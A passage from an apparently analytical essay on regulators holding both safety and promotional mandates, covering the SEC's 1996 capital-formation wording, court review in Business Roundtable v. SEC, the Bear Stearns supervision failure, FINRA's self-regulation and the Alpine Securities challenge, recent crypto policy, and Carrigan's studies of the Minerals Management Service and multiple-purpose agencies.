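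The collision also showed a limit of independent investigation. Since 2008 the NTSB had recommended cockpit equipment that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft, but the FAA had not required it. The board counted the close calls near the airport only after people had died, using records the FAA already held. An outside body with regular access to those records and a duty to publish its findings might have warned of the danger earlier.

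## The Securities and Exchange Commission and the self-regulatory model

Congress founded the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934, after the stock market crash of 1929, to protect investors from fraud and manipulation, which is its safety mandate. Congress only later gave it a promotional duty, to consider helping companies raise money. The SEC leaves much of the daily policing of stockbrokers to a private body that the brokers pay for, and some people want to copy this arrangement for AI.

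### The 1996 securities law

The *National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996* added promotional wording to the securities statutes. President Bill Clinton signed it in October 1996, the same week he signed a law removing promotional wording from the aviation statute after the ValuJet crash. The securities wording applies when the SEC has to judge whether a rule is in the public interest, either while writing its own rule or while reviewing one from a self-regulatory organisation (an industry-funded body that regulates its own members under the SEC's supervision). The SEC must then "also consider, in addition to the protection of investors", whether the rule will promote "efficiency, competition, and capital formation". Capital formation means companies raising money from investors.

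The bill began as the "Capital Markets Deregulation and Liberalization Act". In testimony on it, Arthur Levitt (1995), then the SEC's chairman, called investor protection the agency's "foremost mission" and said that the other aims did not conflict with it. Levitt had a point, because investors who expect fraud stay away or demand a higher return, which makes it more expensive for honest companies to raise money. But the aims do conflict when a rule's costs fall immediately on companies and its benefits are spread thinly over millions of investors. Levitt supported the bill's goal but thought the SEC could meet it by improving its own cost-benefit analysis, without a new statute.

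The 1996 law was an example of layering, because Congress added new aims and kept the old one. Congress had done something similar in 1975, when it told the SEC to help build a national market system. The section of the U.S. Code on that system also names efficiency and competition as aims.

The 1996 law also let the SEC exempt almost any person, security or transaction from the securities statutes if the exemption is in the public interest and consistent with investor protection. This power matters a good deal for new technology.

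### How a duty to consider became a test

In August 2010 the SEC voted three to two to require companies to include shareholders' board candidates in the ballot papers they send out before annual meetings. Until then, a shareholder who wanted to nominate a rival candidate had to prepare and distribute separate papers. The rule covered shareholders who had held at least 3 percent of the votes for three years. Congress had confirmed the SEC's authority to write such a rule a month earlier, in the Dodd-Frank Act.

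The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, and the US Chamber of Commerce sued. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), Judge Douglas Ginsburg wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington that the SEC had assessed the economic effects so poorly that the rule was "arbitrary and capricious". The court had three main complaints:

- The SEC had predicted, without evidence, that some boards would not spend money opposing shareholders' candidates. The Chamber had supplied figures from recent contests, which ranged from $800,000 at smaller companies to $14 million at larger ones, but the SEC made no estimate of its own.
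- The SEC had relied on two unpersuasive studies to predict that companies would perform better. It had discounted others, including one in which companies that gained dissident directors trailed their peers by 19 to 40 percent over two years.
- The SEC had assumed that shareholders would use the rule often when it counted the savings, and seldom when it counted the costs.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce noted that no court had struck down a Dodd-Frank regulation before.

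Critics thought the judges had taken over the SEC's job. Jonathan Guynn, in *The Political Economy of Financial Rulemaking After Business Roundtable*, argued that the judges had given little or no deference to the SEC's view of the costs and benefits, although precedent required only that an agency consider them and give reasons. In slides on the case, the law professor Jay Brown (2012) pointed out that the SEC had published 80 pages of cost-benefit analysis and that the word "deference" does not appear in the opinion.

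The court's third complaint is hard to answer, because no agency should assume two different levels of use in the same analysis. The second complaint is weaker, because the evidence on dissident directors was mixed and deciding which studies to trust is the kind of judgment Congress gives to an expert agency.

This was conversion, because the wording had not changed since 1996, when Congress told the SEC to consider three things, but the court's interpretation had. By 2011 the court was treating that instruction as a duty to "determine as best it can the economic implications of the rule", a phrase from a 2005 decision against the SEC, and striking down rules whose analysis fell short. It had ruled against the SEC on similar grounds in 2010. Mahoney and Thelen would call the business groups opportunists, because they used the possibilities in an existing rule, as employers did when they turned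 the Sherman Act against unions. "Consider" could be interpreted in many ways, and the SEC could not veto the judges' reading.

Guynn predicted that agencies would hire more economists, spend more on each rule and issue fewer of them. The SEC did expand its economics staff, and in 2012 it issued guidance that involved economists in rule-writing from the start. In *The Long Road Back*, Fisch counted the ruling among several events that had done lasting damage to the SEC's reputation.

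Protective rules were still possible after the ruling. In 2014 the same court accepted the SEC's economic analysis of a rule on minerals from war zones, although the SEC had not quantified the benefits. But in 2023 another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, struck down a rule on disclosing share buybacks, partly because the SEC had not tried hard enough to quantify its effects.

Courts have also reviewed the SEC's decisions to withdraw rules. In 2022, the SEC rescinded parts of a rule on firms that advise shareholders how to vote. The Fifth Circuit found that the SEC had not justified the rescission (case documents are on Law360), but the Sixth Circuit upheld it in *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2024), with one judge dissenting. When courts disagree about the same decision, an agency cannot easily predict how much analysis they will require.

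### Voluntary supervision of the investment banks

The SEC's largest experiment with industry-friendly supervision began in 2004 and concerned the net capital rule, which requires stockbrokers to hold enough liquid assets to pay their customers. A broker calculates its net capital by starting with its net worth and deducting a percentage of the value of each security it holds, in case prices fall.

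Under the new programme, the largest brokers could calculate these deductions with their own mathematical models. The SEC expected the deductions to fall by about 40 percent on average and listed this as a major benefit of the rule. Suppose a broker had $10 billion before deductions of $5 billion. A 40 percent cut would reduce the deductions to $3 billion and increase its net capital from $5 billion to $7 billion, although it had raised no money. Its parent company could then move some of the extra $2 billion into other businesses.

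The firms also needed an American supervisor for their whole group, or the European Union would restrict their operations there. No US law gave any agency that authority over the big investment banks. The SEC therefore offered to let them use the lighter capital calculation if they accepted its supervision of the parent company. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley agreed.

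The bargain let the SEC see much more than before. The firms sent it monthly and quarterly financial reports, let it examine their parent companies' books and told it how they managed risk. They had to report a ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets under the international Basel standards, and to warn the SEC if it was likely to fall below 10 percent. They also had to hold enough cash and liquid assets to last a year without unsecured loans. About 13 SEC staff, in teams of three, monitored the firms, and another seven inspected them.

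In March 2008 lenders stopped renewing their loans to Bear Stearns, and it collapsed within a week. The SEC's inspector general concluded in *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) that the programme had failed in its mission. Bear Stearns had met the capital and liquidity requirements throughout, which suggested that the requirements were too low. Its assets were about 33 times its capital, and the programme set no limit on that ratio.

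The inspector general also found that SEC staff had seen many of the dangers. They knew that Bear Stearns held more mortgage securities than its internal limits allowed, and that its risk managers were short of staff, sometimes lacked expertise in mortgages and sat close to the traders they were meant to check. But SEC staff did not make the bank reduce its mortgage holdings or borrowing. The SEC had also admitted four of the five firms before finishing its inspections of them.

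These findings resemble absorption, because the staff had information that warranted tougher treatment, yet the firms kept their concessions. Promoting the industry was certainly a concern at the time. The inspector general recalled that, before the crisis, people in the industry had worried mainly that American regulators demanded more capital than foreign ones. But the staff may also have held back because the firms met the Basel standard and could leave the programme if they disliked it.

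SEC officials disagreed about the report, but Chairman Christopher Cox supported all 26 of its recommendations and blamed the programme's legal basis for its failure. The next day, he said in a statement that it was "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work", and the SEC closed the programme. By then one of the other four banks had gone bankrupt, one had agreed to a sale and two were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve.

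The division that ran the programme called the report fundamentally flawed. It complained that the inspector general's expert had spent only three hours with its staff and the report relied on informal notes that senior managers had never seen. It also said that Bear Stearns had failed because of a run by lenders, which no applicable standard accounted for. The division's director, Erik Sirri, later testified that no parent company's pool of liquid assets can withstand such a run (ThinkAdvisor, 2009). The inspector general did not claim to have shown that poor supervision caused the collapse.

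### How much the programme mattered

Lee Pickard, who had held a post like Sirri's in the 1970s, argued in 2008 that the new calculation had let the banks borrow far more. Sirri answered that the SEC "did not undo any leverage restrictions in 2004", and the economist Andrew Lo treated Pickard's claim as an error that other scholars had repeated. *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?* (Kwak 2012) found that both accounts were partly right. The SEC had kept the limit on a broker's debts relative to its net capital, but it had changed how brokers calculated that capital. Kwak did not know how much this change had added to the banks' borrowing and thought it might not be much.

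The sceptics' best evidence is that the banks' leverage was as high in 1997 and 1998 as it was just before the financial crisis. Naked Capitalism's *Debunking the Myth That an SEC Capital Rule Change* (2012) pointed this out, and Lo had made the same argument earlier. Kwak answered that a return to the leverage of 1998 was itself a bad sign, because the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had its crisis that year.

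The SEC's concession may have done harm by changing what the investment banks bought, even if overall leverage rose only modestly. Nadauld and Sherlund (2013), in *The Impact of Securitization on the Expansion of Subprime Credit*, found that after 2004 the five investment banks bought disproportionately more subprime mortgages, which they packaged into securities. In the postcodes most affected, lenders turned down fewer applicants and made more subprime loans, and more borrowers later defaulted. The finding depends on the assumption that the banks' buying changed for reasons outside the local lending market.

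The programme probably contributed to the crisis without being a main cause of it. Banks that never joined, supervised by regulators with other mandates, also failed or needed rescue. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2009 that examiners at several agencies had identified before the crisis weaknesses in large institutions' risk management.

*Financial Regulatory Agency Behavior* (2024) gives another reason not to overemphasize an agency's formal structure. It followed the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators from the 1960s to 2006 and found that the priority they gave to consumer protection varied with politics, financial crises and their own histories. The study did not cover the SEC, but all three agencies had several goals that Congress had not clearly ranked.

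### How FINRA works

The Maloney Act of 1938 let associations of brokers register with the SEC and regulate their own members. Since 1983, almost every firm that trades securities for the public has had to join one. In 2007, the National Association of Securities Dealers merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which most brokers must now join. FINRA is a private, non-profit corporation, but a broker it expels effectively loses the right to do business with the public.

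| Function | What FINRA does | What the SEC does |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Charges members fees based on revenue, staff and trading | Receives filings of fee changes and can suspend them |
| Rules | Drafts them, with advice from members and the public | Publishes them for comment and approves or rejects most of them |
| Examinations | Inspects firms regularly and after complaints | Inspects FINRA and some of the same firms |
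| Discipline | Fines, suspends or expels members and their staff | Hears appeals and can cancel or reduce penalties |

The SEC normally has 45 days to act on a proposed FINRA rule, though it can extend this to 240. It must apply the 1996 test to these rules too, so it has to consider how FINRA's protective rules would affect competition and capital formation. The 1996 law also required the SEC and the self-regulatory bodies to share examination reports and avoid duplicating each other's work.

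In a disciplinary case, FINRA's enforcement staff bring a complaint before a panel, which usually consists of a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The losing side can appeal to a FINRA council, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Most cases settle long before that.

Member funding makes it easier for supervision to grow with the industry. Investment advisers, by contrast, have no equivalent of FINRA, and the SEC examines them itself. Levitt testified in 1995 that the number of advisers had grown by more than 500 percent in ten years, much faster than the SEC's resources, and that the SEC was examining smaller advisers on average once every 44 years.

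The drawback of self-regulation is that the industry pays its own regulator and helps to judge its own cases. The main risk is capture, since FINRA is not part of a ministry that wants brokers to sell more shares. Public members outnumber industry members on FINRA's board, which reduces the risk, but large firms still have more time and money than small investors to spend on influencing FINRA.

### FINRA's record

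FINRA has sometimes been tough on prominent members. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, its largest penalty ever, for misleading customers and for outages that kept them from trading.

FINRA's worst known failures concern two investment frauds that collapsed around the end of 2008. A review commissioned by its board found that, between 2003 and 2005, at least five sources had given the organisation credible warnings about the financier Allen Stanford. Staff had hesitated partly because they doubted that they had authority over Stanford's certificates of deposit. FINRA's examiners had also missed signs of Bernard Madoff's fraud. But the SEC missed that fraud too, despite receiving detailed complaints about Madoff since 1992, so the case is weak evidence on whether a public agency would do better.

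Using FINRA's own disciplinary database, the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru reported in 2019 that about 7 percent of financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. About half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those who lost their jobs found work in the industry within a year. FINRA deserves some credit for publishing the records that made the study possible, but it has let many repeat offenders keep working.

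The SEC has not always supervised FINRA closely. In 2012 the GAO reported that the SEC had regularly inspected FINRA's regulatory programmes but had done little or no review of other matters, including governance and executive pay. A self-regulatory system needs a strong public supervisor, but supervision is easy to neglect when the private body appears to be doing the work.

### The challenge in *Alpine Securities*

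FINRA's status as a private body with public powers has become a constitutional problem. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered the expulsion of Alpine Securities, a small firm in Utah, for charging customers unreasonable fees, including a monthly fee of $5,000 per account. While Alpine was appealing within FINRA, enforcement staff accused it of breaking an interim order and sought to expel it at once. Alpine sued, arguing that FINRA was exercising government power without proper government control.

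In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The majority thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that a private body may not impose such a penalty alone, since expulsion could destroy the firm before the government reviewed the case. The court let the rest of FINRA's proceeding continue, though the dissenting judge wanted to stop all of it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025.

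The ruling was preliminary and left most of FINRA's powers intact, but it shows a problem with the self-regulatory model. If courts treat FINRA as private, the SEC must control its most serious decisions, and if they treat it as part of the government, the president or the SEC may have to appoint its officials. More SEC control would also give the president more influence over FINRA, because after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can probably dismiss SEC commissioners at will.

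### Crypto-assets and other new products

By 2010 the SEC was describing capital formation as part of its mission, rather than just something to consider. According to a speech on the SEC's website, its mission was to "protect investors, maintain fair, orderly, and efficient markets, and facilitate capital formation". The agency thus listed capital formation alongside investor protection, though Congress had not told it to treat the two as equal.

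The balance shifted further in 2025. Under its previous chairman, Gary Gensler, the SEC had treated most crypto-assets (digital tokens recorded on shared ledgers) as securities and sued several trading platforms for failing to register. It dropped its cases against Coinbase, Kraken and Binance between February and May 2025. Paul Atkins, who became chairman that April, gave priority to writing clear rules for crypto. In July he announced "Project Crypto", a plan to adapt the securities rules and bring crypto business back to the United States.

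In September 2025 the SEC approved general standards that let exchanges list qualifying crypto funds without seeking permission for each one. In March 2026 it issued an interpretation that most crypto-assets are not themselves securities, although a sale can still come under securities law if the seller promises profits from its own efforts. Atkins also outlined exemptions that would let young crypto projects raise limited sums with lighter disclosure.

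Other changes came from the SEC's staff, who announced that they did not regard typical meme coins (tokens based on internet jokes) as securities. In December 2025 they told the company that holds most American shares that they would not recommend enforcement action against a limited trial of digital tokens representing those shares.

Supporters of the new policy have good reason to complain that, under the old one, firms asked the SEC for years which tokens it regulated and often learned the answer when it sued them. In January 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that the SEC had not adequately explained its refusal to write crypto rules. Legal uncertainty also raises the cost of capital, because investors demand a higher return from a company that a regulator might shut down. Clear exemptions could lower that cost and keep new firms from moving abroad.

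Critics answer that the SEC could have written clear rules that still made crypto firms register and disclose their finances. The exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing, the sort of loss that rules on custody and disclosure exist to prevent. Lighter disclosure can also raise the cost of capital, since buyers who cannot tell honest projects from frauds will offer less for both. Caroline Crenshaw, the SEC's last Democratic commissioner, made several of these criticisms before leaving in January 2026.

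The conversion of the 1996 law also makes it easier to relax enforcement than to write new protections. Adopting or repealing a rule requires an economic analysis that can survive a lawsuit. In a letter urging the SEC to repeal its 2024 climate disclosure rule, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce again argued partly from costs. The SEC needs no such analysis to drop a lawsuit or issue a staff statement, and outsiders can rarely challenge either in court. The drawback for the crypto industry is that a later commission can reverse staff statements just as easily.

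It is hard to say whether absorption or capture explains the change. Crypto companies spent heavily on the 2024 elections, which points to capture. But President Trump had promised to make the country the world's crypto capital, and his family owned crypto businesses, so the pressure also came from the president. The SEC's change of view may also be sincere, since Atkins and Commissioner Hester Peirce had criticised its approach long before 2025. The SEC still brings fraud cases, and how often it brings them against well-connected crypto firms would be better evidence than its speeches.

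The SEC has also dropped a proposal for special rules on AI. In 2023 it proposed requiring brokers and investment advisers to remove conflicts of interest from software that predicts or steers customers' behaviour, such as an app that nudges people to trade more because the firm earns more when they do. Firms objected that the definition of such software was broad enough to cover ordinary spreadsheets. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew the proposal along with 13 others, leaving the software under the general duties that brokers and advisers already owe their customers.

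## The offshore oil regulator and the statistical tests of combined missions

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) sold companies the right to drill for oil and gas under US federal waters, collected the government's share of the proceeds, and regulated the drilling. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, critics blamed this combination of jobs, and the Interior Department split the agency into three. The political scientist Christopher Carrigan disputes the critics' account of the MMS, although his statistics show that agencies that combine regulation with other missions perform worse on average than those that only regulate.

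### Why Interior combined the jobs

Before 1982, two agencies in the Interior Department shared the offshore work. The Bureau of Land Management sold the leases, and the US Geological Survey supervised the drilling and collected royalties, the share of the oil's value that companies owe the government. A commission under David Linowes reported in 1982 that the government was losing several hundred million dollars a year, because the Survey collected royalties poorly and failed to stop companies from taking oil without reporting it. The commission thought the job needed financial managers and didn't belong in a scientific agency. The two agencies also duplicated some tasks, neglected others and fought over who was responsible.

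Secretary of the Interior James Watt created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in January 1982. Over the next year or so, he gave it all the offshore work and the collection of royalties from onshore federal land. In his Harvard dissertation, *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan (2012) stresses that the merger had wide support. The House Appropriations Committee backed it, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had already recommended that Interior consider consolidating the work.

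This was displacement, since a new agency took over from the old ones to make related tasks work together. Scientists at the Geological Survey had neglected collecting money, which also shows that safety is not always the mission that suffers in a combined agency.

### Deepwater Horizon and the split

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. About 4.9 million barrels of oil flowed into the Gulf before BP closed the well.

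The MMS already had a poor reputation. In 2008 Interior's inspector general had reported that oil companies gave meals, trips and parties to MMS staff who sold the oil the government took in place of cash royalties. In May 2010 the inspector general described similar gifts to inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana, who had gone hunting and fishing with people from the industry until about 2007. One employee explained that almost all the inspectors had once worked on the same platforms.

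These gifts suggest capture, because the companies were winning over individual officials. Some MMS scientists told reporters, mostly anonymously, that managers routinely overruled studies that found environmental risks in drilling. That complaint fits absorption better because, if it was true, the agency was holding back findings that would have slowed its own leasing.

The MMS had also let its rules fall behind the industry. In 1991 it began discussing with oil companies whether they should have formal systems for managing safety offshore, but the resulting standard remained voluntary until after the spill. In the five years after Congress cut royalties on deep-water oil in 1995, the average water depth at producing Gulf wells grew by more than 1,000 feet. This was drift, because the MMS knew about the gap in its rules and could have closed it by making the standard compulsory.

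On 19 May 2010 Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that his department would divide the agency's "three distinct and conflicting missions". The Office of Natural Resources Revenue took over royalties that October. A year later the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management took over leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement became responsible for enforcing drilling rules.

### The successor bureaus

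All three bodies stayed inside the Interior Department, so the same secretary remained responsible for both selling leases and making drilling safe. In February 2011 GAO put Interior's management of oil and gas on its list of high-risk government programmes, partly because the department was reorganising while it struggled with its ordinary work.

Five years later, in 2016, GAO reported that the safety bureau still relied on policies for investigating accidents that dated from before the spill. It also found that a new reorganisation of environmental enforcement was undoing reforms Interior had made because of the spill. In 2024 GAO criticised the bureau for failing to make companies remove old equipment on time. More than three-quarters of the idle wells and platforms that companies were supposed to deal with in the Gulf were overdue.

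The bureau's rule on preventing blowouts, the kind of accident that destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, is a better test of whether separation protects safety from promotion. The bureau issued the rule in 2016. President Trump ordered a review of it in 2017 as part of a plan to expand offshore drilling, and in 2019 the bureau loosened parts of it but left most provisions unchanged. In 2023, under President Biden, the bureau tightened several provisions again. It had no duty to sell leases during these years, yet its rules followed the president's energy policy.

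Interior considered recombining the leasing and safety bureaus in 2017 but did not, and they were still separate at the start of 2025.

### Carrigan's case against the usual story

Critics argued that an agency that collects royalties will go easy on safety, because royalties depend on production and strict safety rules can slow it. Carrigan replies that the people who collected the royalties hardly worked with the people who policed the drilling.

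The revenue division had its main office near Denver, while most of the offshore division worked in New Orleans and along the Gulf coast. In September 2008 Colorado had 56 percent of the agency's accounting and budget staff but only 5 percent of its engineers and investigators. Louisiana had 69 percent of the engineers and investigators and almost none of the accountants. The divisions' computer systems did not fully connect, and when companies corrected their production figures, offshore staff failed to tell the people who checked royalties. The offshore division was therefore making it harder to collect money, the opposite of what the critics' argument implies.

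Salazar's plan for the split supports Carrigan on this point. It said that the revenue office could move quickly because it was already "largely intact", but that leasing and safety would take longer to separate because their work was closely connected.

Critics also objected that Congress let the MMS keep some of the rent it collected from oil companies. Carrigan answers that this rent came only from leases that were not yet producing oil and that Congress set the maximum in advance, so approving more wells would have brought the offshore division no extra money. The division did need money, because its budget had fallen by 38 percent after inflation in the 15 years to 1997. After Congress let it spend the rent on its main programmes, its budget grew by 34 percent in 12 years.

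Carrigan thinks political demand for oil explains the agency's laxity better than its structure does. Between 1982 and 1994, Congress held 21 hearings with witnesses from the agency that dealt seriously with offshore regulation, but it held only one in the next 15 years. A 2006 law ordered the agency to offer 8.3 million acres of the Gulf for lease within a year, including 5.8 million that had been off limits. Public opinion was moving the same way. In a 1991 Gallup poll, people who put environmental protection ahead of economic growth outnumbered those who put growth first by almost four to one, but by early 2010 slightly more people put growth first. Less than three weeks before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, President Obama said that oil rigs "generally don't cause spills".

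The agency's record gave people some reason to believe this. Offshore drilling and production spilled almost 380,000 barrels between 1965 and 1970 but only about 10,000 between 1992 and 1997. However, as Carrigan acknowledges, a low count of ordinary spills is little help in estimating the chance of a rare and very large one.

### How well the challenge holds up

Carrigan's argument is convincing for inspectors, since an inspector in Louisiana had little reason to think about the royalty accounts in Colorado. It is weaker for the senior officials who ran both divisions, and Carrigan grants that they might have been willing to sacrifice safety for revenue.

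His budget figures also show a drawback of sharing an agency, which he does not emphasise. Congress often responded to failures in royalty collection by giving the revenue division more money, and the offshore division tended to get less. Before 1997, an extra $1 million for revenue was associated with about $2 million less for offshore work. Carrigan takes this rivalry as evidence that the divisions were not conspiring to maximise revenue. That seems right, but a separate safety agency would not have had to compete with the royalty collectors for the same budget. But the figures cover only 27 years, and both budgets were following long trends, so changes in one may not have caused changes in the other.

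Leasing is a harder case for Carrigan, because Watt had deliberately put it in the same division as safety. From 1996 to 2009 the budgets for leasing and for finding oil each grew by 3.7 percent a year, while the budget for safety regulation grew by 2.3 percent. Political demand explains why the safety budget grew more slowly. But combining leasing and safety may have made the shift easier, since the division's managers could move attention from safety to leasing without anyone outside it having to agree.

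Carrigan accepts that separation could help if it shielded safety officials from political pressure, but doubts it would have helped much when Congress, the president and the public all wanted more oil. The later history of the blowout rule supports him. The critics were probably wrong about royalties and partly right about leasing. Neither structural problem mattered as much as politicians' wish for oil.

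### Testing 144 agencies

One agency's record cannot show whether combined missions usually do harm, so Carrigan analysed scores from the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), which President George W. Bush's budget office used to grade almost every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. Examiners scored each programme on purpose, planning, management and results. Carrigan used only the results score, which ran from 0 to 100 and measured how far a programme had met its goals.

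He matched 1,062 programmes to 144 agencies and gave each agency an average score, giving more weight to better-funded programmes. An agency counted as a multiple-purpose regulator if it had at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind, such as grants, loans, research, equipment purchases or direct services.

| Type of agency | Number | Average results score |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
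| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Multiple-purpose regulator | 38 | 47.9 |

According to a Cato Institute review of Carrigan's later book, multiple-purpose regulators scored 32 percent lower than other regulators and 17 percent lower than non-regulators. These percentages use the lower score as the base. With the higher score as the base, which is the usual method, the gaps are 24 and 15 percent.

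Carrigan then controlled for each agency's budget and its political reputation, as measured by a survey that placed agencies on a scale from liberal to conservative. The multiple-purpose regulators still scored 9.5 points lower than the rest, though the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 17 points. The estimate was also 9.5 points when he compared agencies within the same department, which makes it less likely that a few badly run departments explain the gap.

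The multiple-purpose regulators did about equally badly at both kinds of work, averaging 49.0 on their regulatory programmes and 48.2 on the others. These scores fit poorly with the expectation that only the safety mandate suffers. If these agencies were generally sacrificing regulation for their other missions, they should have scored better on those missions.

Carrigan also checked whether combining programmes of any kind lowers scores. He found a clear effect only for regulation and for services that the government provides directly, and he concludes that regulators have particular trouble with extra missions. This conclusion is less certain than it sounds, because some of the other estimates were nearly as large but less precise. For example, agencies that combined block grants with other programmes scored about 7 points lower, and the real effect could have been as large as the one for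 regulators.

### Do staff know what their agency wants?

Researchers who study goal ambiguity expect it to make combined agencies perform badly. Carrigan tested this with a government survey that asked federal employees whether they agreed with the statement "I know how my work relates to the agency's goals and priorities." The survey drew more than 200,000 responses in both 2006 and 2008.

In multiple-purpose regulators, 29 percent of staff strongly agreed, compared with 32 percent elsewhere. Agencies with clearer goals by this measure also had higher PART scores. But when Carrigan added the measure to his analysis, the gap in PART scores between multiple-purpose regulators and other agencies shrank only from 9.5 points to 8.2, so goal ambiguity accounted for about a seventh of it. In comparisons within departments, the measure explained almost nothing.

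The survey question may not capture the kind of ambiguity that matters most here. A safety inspector can know exactly how inspections serve the agency's goals and also know that managers care more about leases. Carrigan also tried a broader measure, with questions about how well managers communicate goals and review progress, and the results barely changed. But that measure still doesn't cover which goal takes priority when two conflict.

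### What PART scores leave out

A PART results score measures whether a programme met goals that its own agency helped to set. It does not measure how strict a regulator is, how many accidents it prevents, or whether its goals were worthwhile. A licensing office could score well by issuing every licence on time, and a safety office that its host agency had absorbed could score well if its goals were easy enough. The scores are evidence of how well agencies manage their work, which is only part of what we want to know about a safety regulator.

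The ratings also had a political slant. A shift towards the conservative end of the scale, about as large as the gap between the Labor Department and the Interior Department, went with a score 11 points higher, which is more than the whole effect of combining missions. Carrigan adjusted for this, but the adjustment relies on a survey that rated some departments only as a whole.

Because missions were not assigned to agencies at random, Congress may have given several to agencies whose work is unusually hard, and those agencies might score badly under any structure. Carrigan answers one version of this objection by arguing that if politicians tend to break up combined agencies that fail, the ones that remain should be the better ones, so the true effect would be larger than his estimate.

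The classification is the biggest limitation for the question of dual mandates. A regulator that also funds research counts as multiple-purpose even if it has no duty to help an industry grow. The MMS's royalty work would have counted too, although collecting money from an industry is not the same as promoting it.

Carrigan's later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), finds that federal agencies with more programmes perform worse, largely because they are more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same people or firms. When an agency must both support and restrain the same group, its staff become less certain about its priorities, which helps to explain the worse performance. A body that promotes an industry and polices its safety faces this conflict. An agency that supports one group and regulates another should have less trouble,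 even if it runs just as many programmes.

### Independence from the president

A regulator can have a single mission and still take orders from a minister, as the offshore safety bureau does. Carrigan and Poole (2015), in *Structuring Regulators*, call an agency's relationship with politicians its vertical structure and the range of its tasks its horizontal structure. Splitting the MMS changed the horizontal structure of offshore regulation but left the vertical structure largely unchanged.

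The PART ratings provide some evidence on vertical structure. Independent commissions ran 75 of the rated programmes, and 37 of these (49 percent) earned the top grade of "effective", compared with 17 percent of the 941 programmes in other agencies. However, the commissions also had a slightly larger share of programmes that could not demonstrate results.

Part of the commissions' advantage came from running more of the kinds of programme that tended to score well. Regressions from 2022 that controlled for programme type still showed higher ratings in independent agencies. Research programmes accounted for much of the remaining advantage, though the commissions had few of them. One possible reason is that leaders from different parties challenge each other's assumptions, which would help when the facts are uncertain.

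These results modestly support the case for an independent safety body, but they don't show that independence makes regulation safer. They also predate *Trump v. Slaughter*, which weakened agency independence.

### Effort goes where the counting is

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model that may explain why an agency might neglect safety even if nobody intends it. In the model, a worker divides limited time between two tasks, and the employer can easily measure the results of one but hardly those of the other. If the employer rewards the results it can measure, the worker moves effort to that task and away from the other, and a stronger reward moves more effort.

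Suppose an official spends 40 hours a week licensing and inspecting oil rigs. Reviewing a licence takes four hours. Inspecting a rig takes five hours, or four if the inspector reviewed its licence and already knows the design. Each licence is worth $10,000 to the public. Each inspection cuts the chance of a $500 million accident by one in 10,000, so it is worth $50,000 on average.

With a fixed salary, the official splits the week evenly, issuing five licences and carrying out five inspections. Then the ministry starts paying a bonus for each licence. It cannot pay one for each avoided accident, because nobody can count those. Suppose the official still does one inspection a week out of conscience, although in the simplest version of the model the inspections would stop altogether.

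The ministry could instead give licensing and inspection to different people and pay the inspectors a fixed salary. The bonus would no longer draw time away from inspections, but each one would take five hours. The table shows the average weekly output per official:

| Arrangement | Licences | Inspections | Value to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same official, fixed salary | 5 | 5 | $300,000 |
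| Separate officials | 5 | 4 | $250,000 |
| Same official, bonus for licences | 9 | 1 | $140,000 |

Licences rise by 80 percent, so the bonus looks like a success. Over a 50-week year the official does 200 fewer inspections, which raises the chance of an accident by about two percentage points. The minister will probably see no accident that year and may conclude that the inspections were unnecessary.

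In the model, splitting the tasks is therefore better when somebody will keep rewarding the countable task however the other one is done. If the ministry can credibly commit to not doing this, the tasks are better together, because the official who licenses a rig learns things that make inspecting it quicker. Carrigan's later book, also called *Structured to Fail?*, makes the related point that two goals can conflict even when the tasks behind them help each other. Research on goal ambiguity usually treats goals and tasks as the same thing.

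Deadlines, promotions and praise from Congress can push civil servants to issue licences just as a bonus per licence would, though such bonuses are rare. Every MMS budget listed lease sales and royalties, but no record showed the blowouts that inspectors had prevented. President Trump's deadlines for reactor reviews put similar pressure on the NRC, even though it is a separate agency. Splitting an agency therefore doesn't help much if the new safety body must also meet a target for licences.

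### Carrigan's model of the politician's choice

Carrigan built a model of a politician who must decide whether to give two goals to one agency or split them between two. In his example, the goals are to prevent a large oil spill and to collect a set amount of revenue. The politician gains most if the government achieves both, less if it achieves only one, and nothing if it fails at both.

The politician knows which goal matters more but does not tell a combined agency clearly. The agency knows more about the industry and can see when outside events, such as a rise in the oil price, make one goal easier or harder. A combined agency can respond by moving staff from the easier task to the harder one. However, it may misjudge which goal the politician would rather give up. Two separate agencies avoid that mistake because each has only one goal, but they can't share staff as easily.

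Suppose the politician values achieving both goals at 1.5, only preventing a spill at 0.7 and only collecting the revenue at 0.3. When a combined agency can achieve only one goal, it picks the more valuable one four times in five. The average value in those cases is 0.62 instead of 0.7, a loss of 0.08 due to ambiguity. When the agency can move staff and achieve both goals instead of only preventing a spill, the politician gains 0.8. With these invented numbers, one such gain offsets the loss from ten cases in which the agency had to guess.

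Combining therefore looks better as success at both goals together becomes more valuable, and splitting looks better as the politician's priorities become harder to read. The answer also depends on how outside events affect the two goals:

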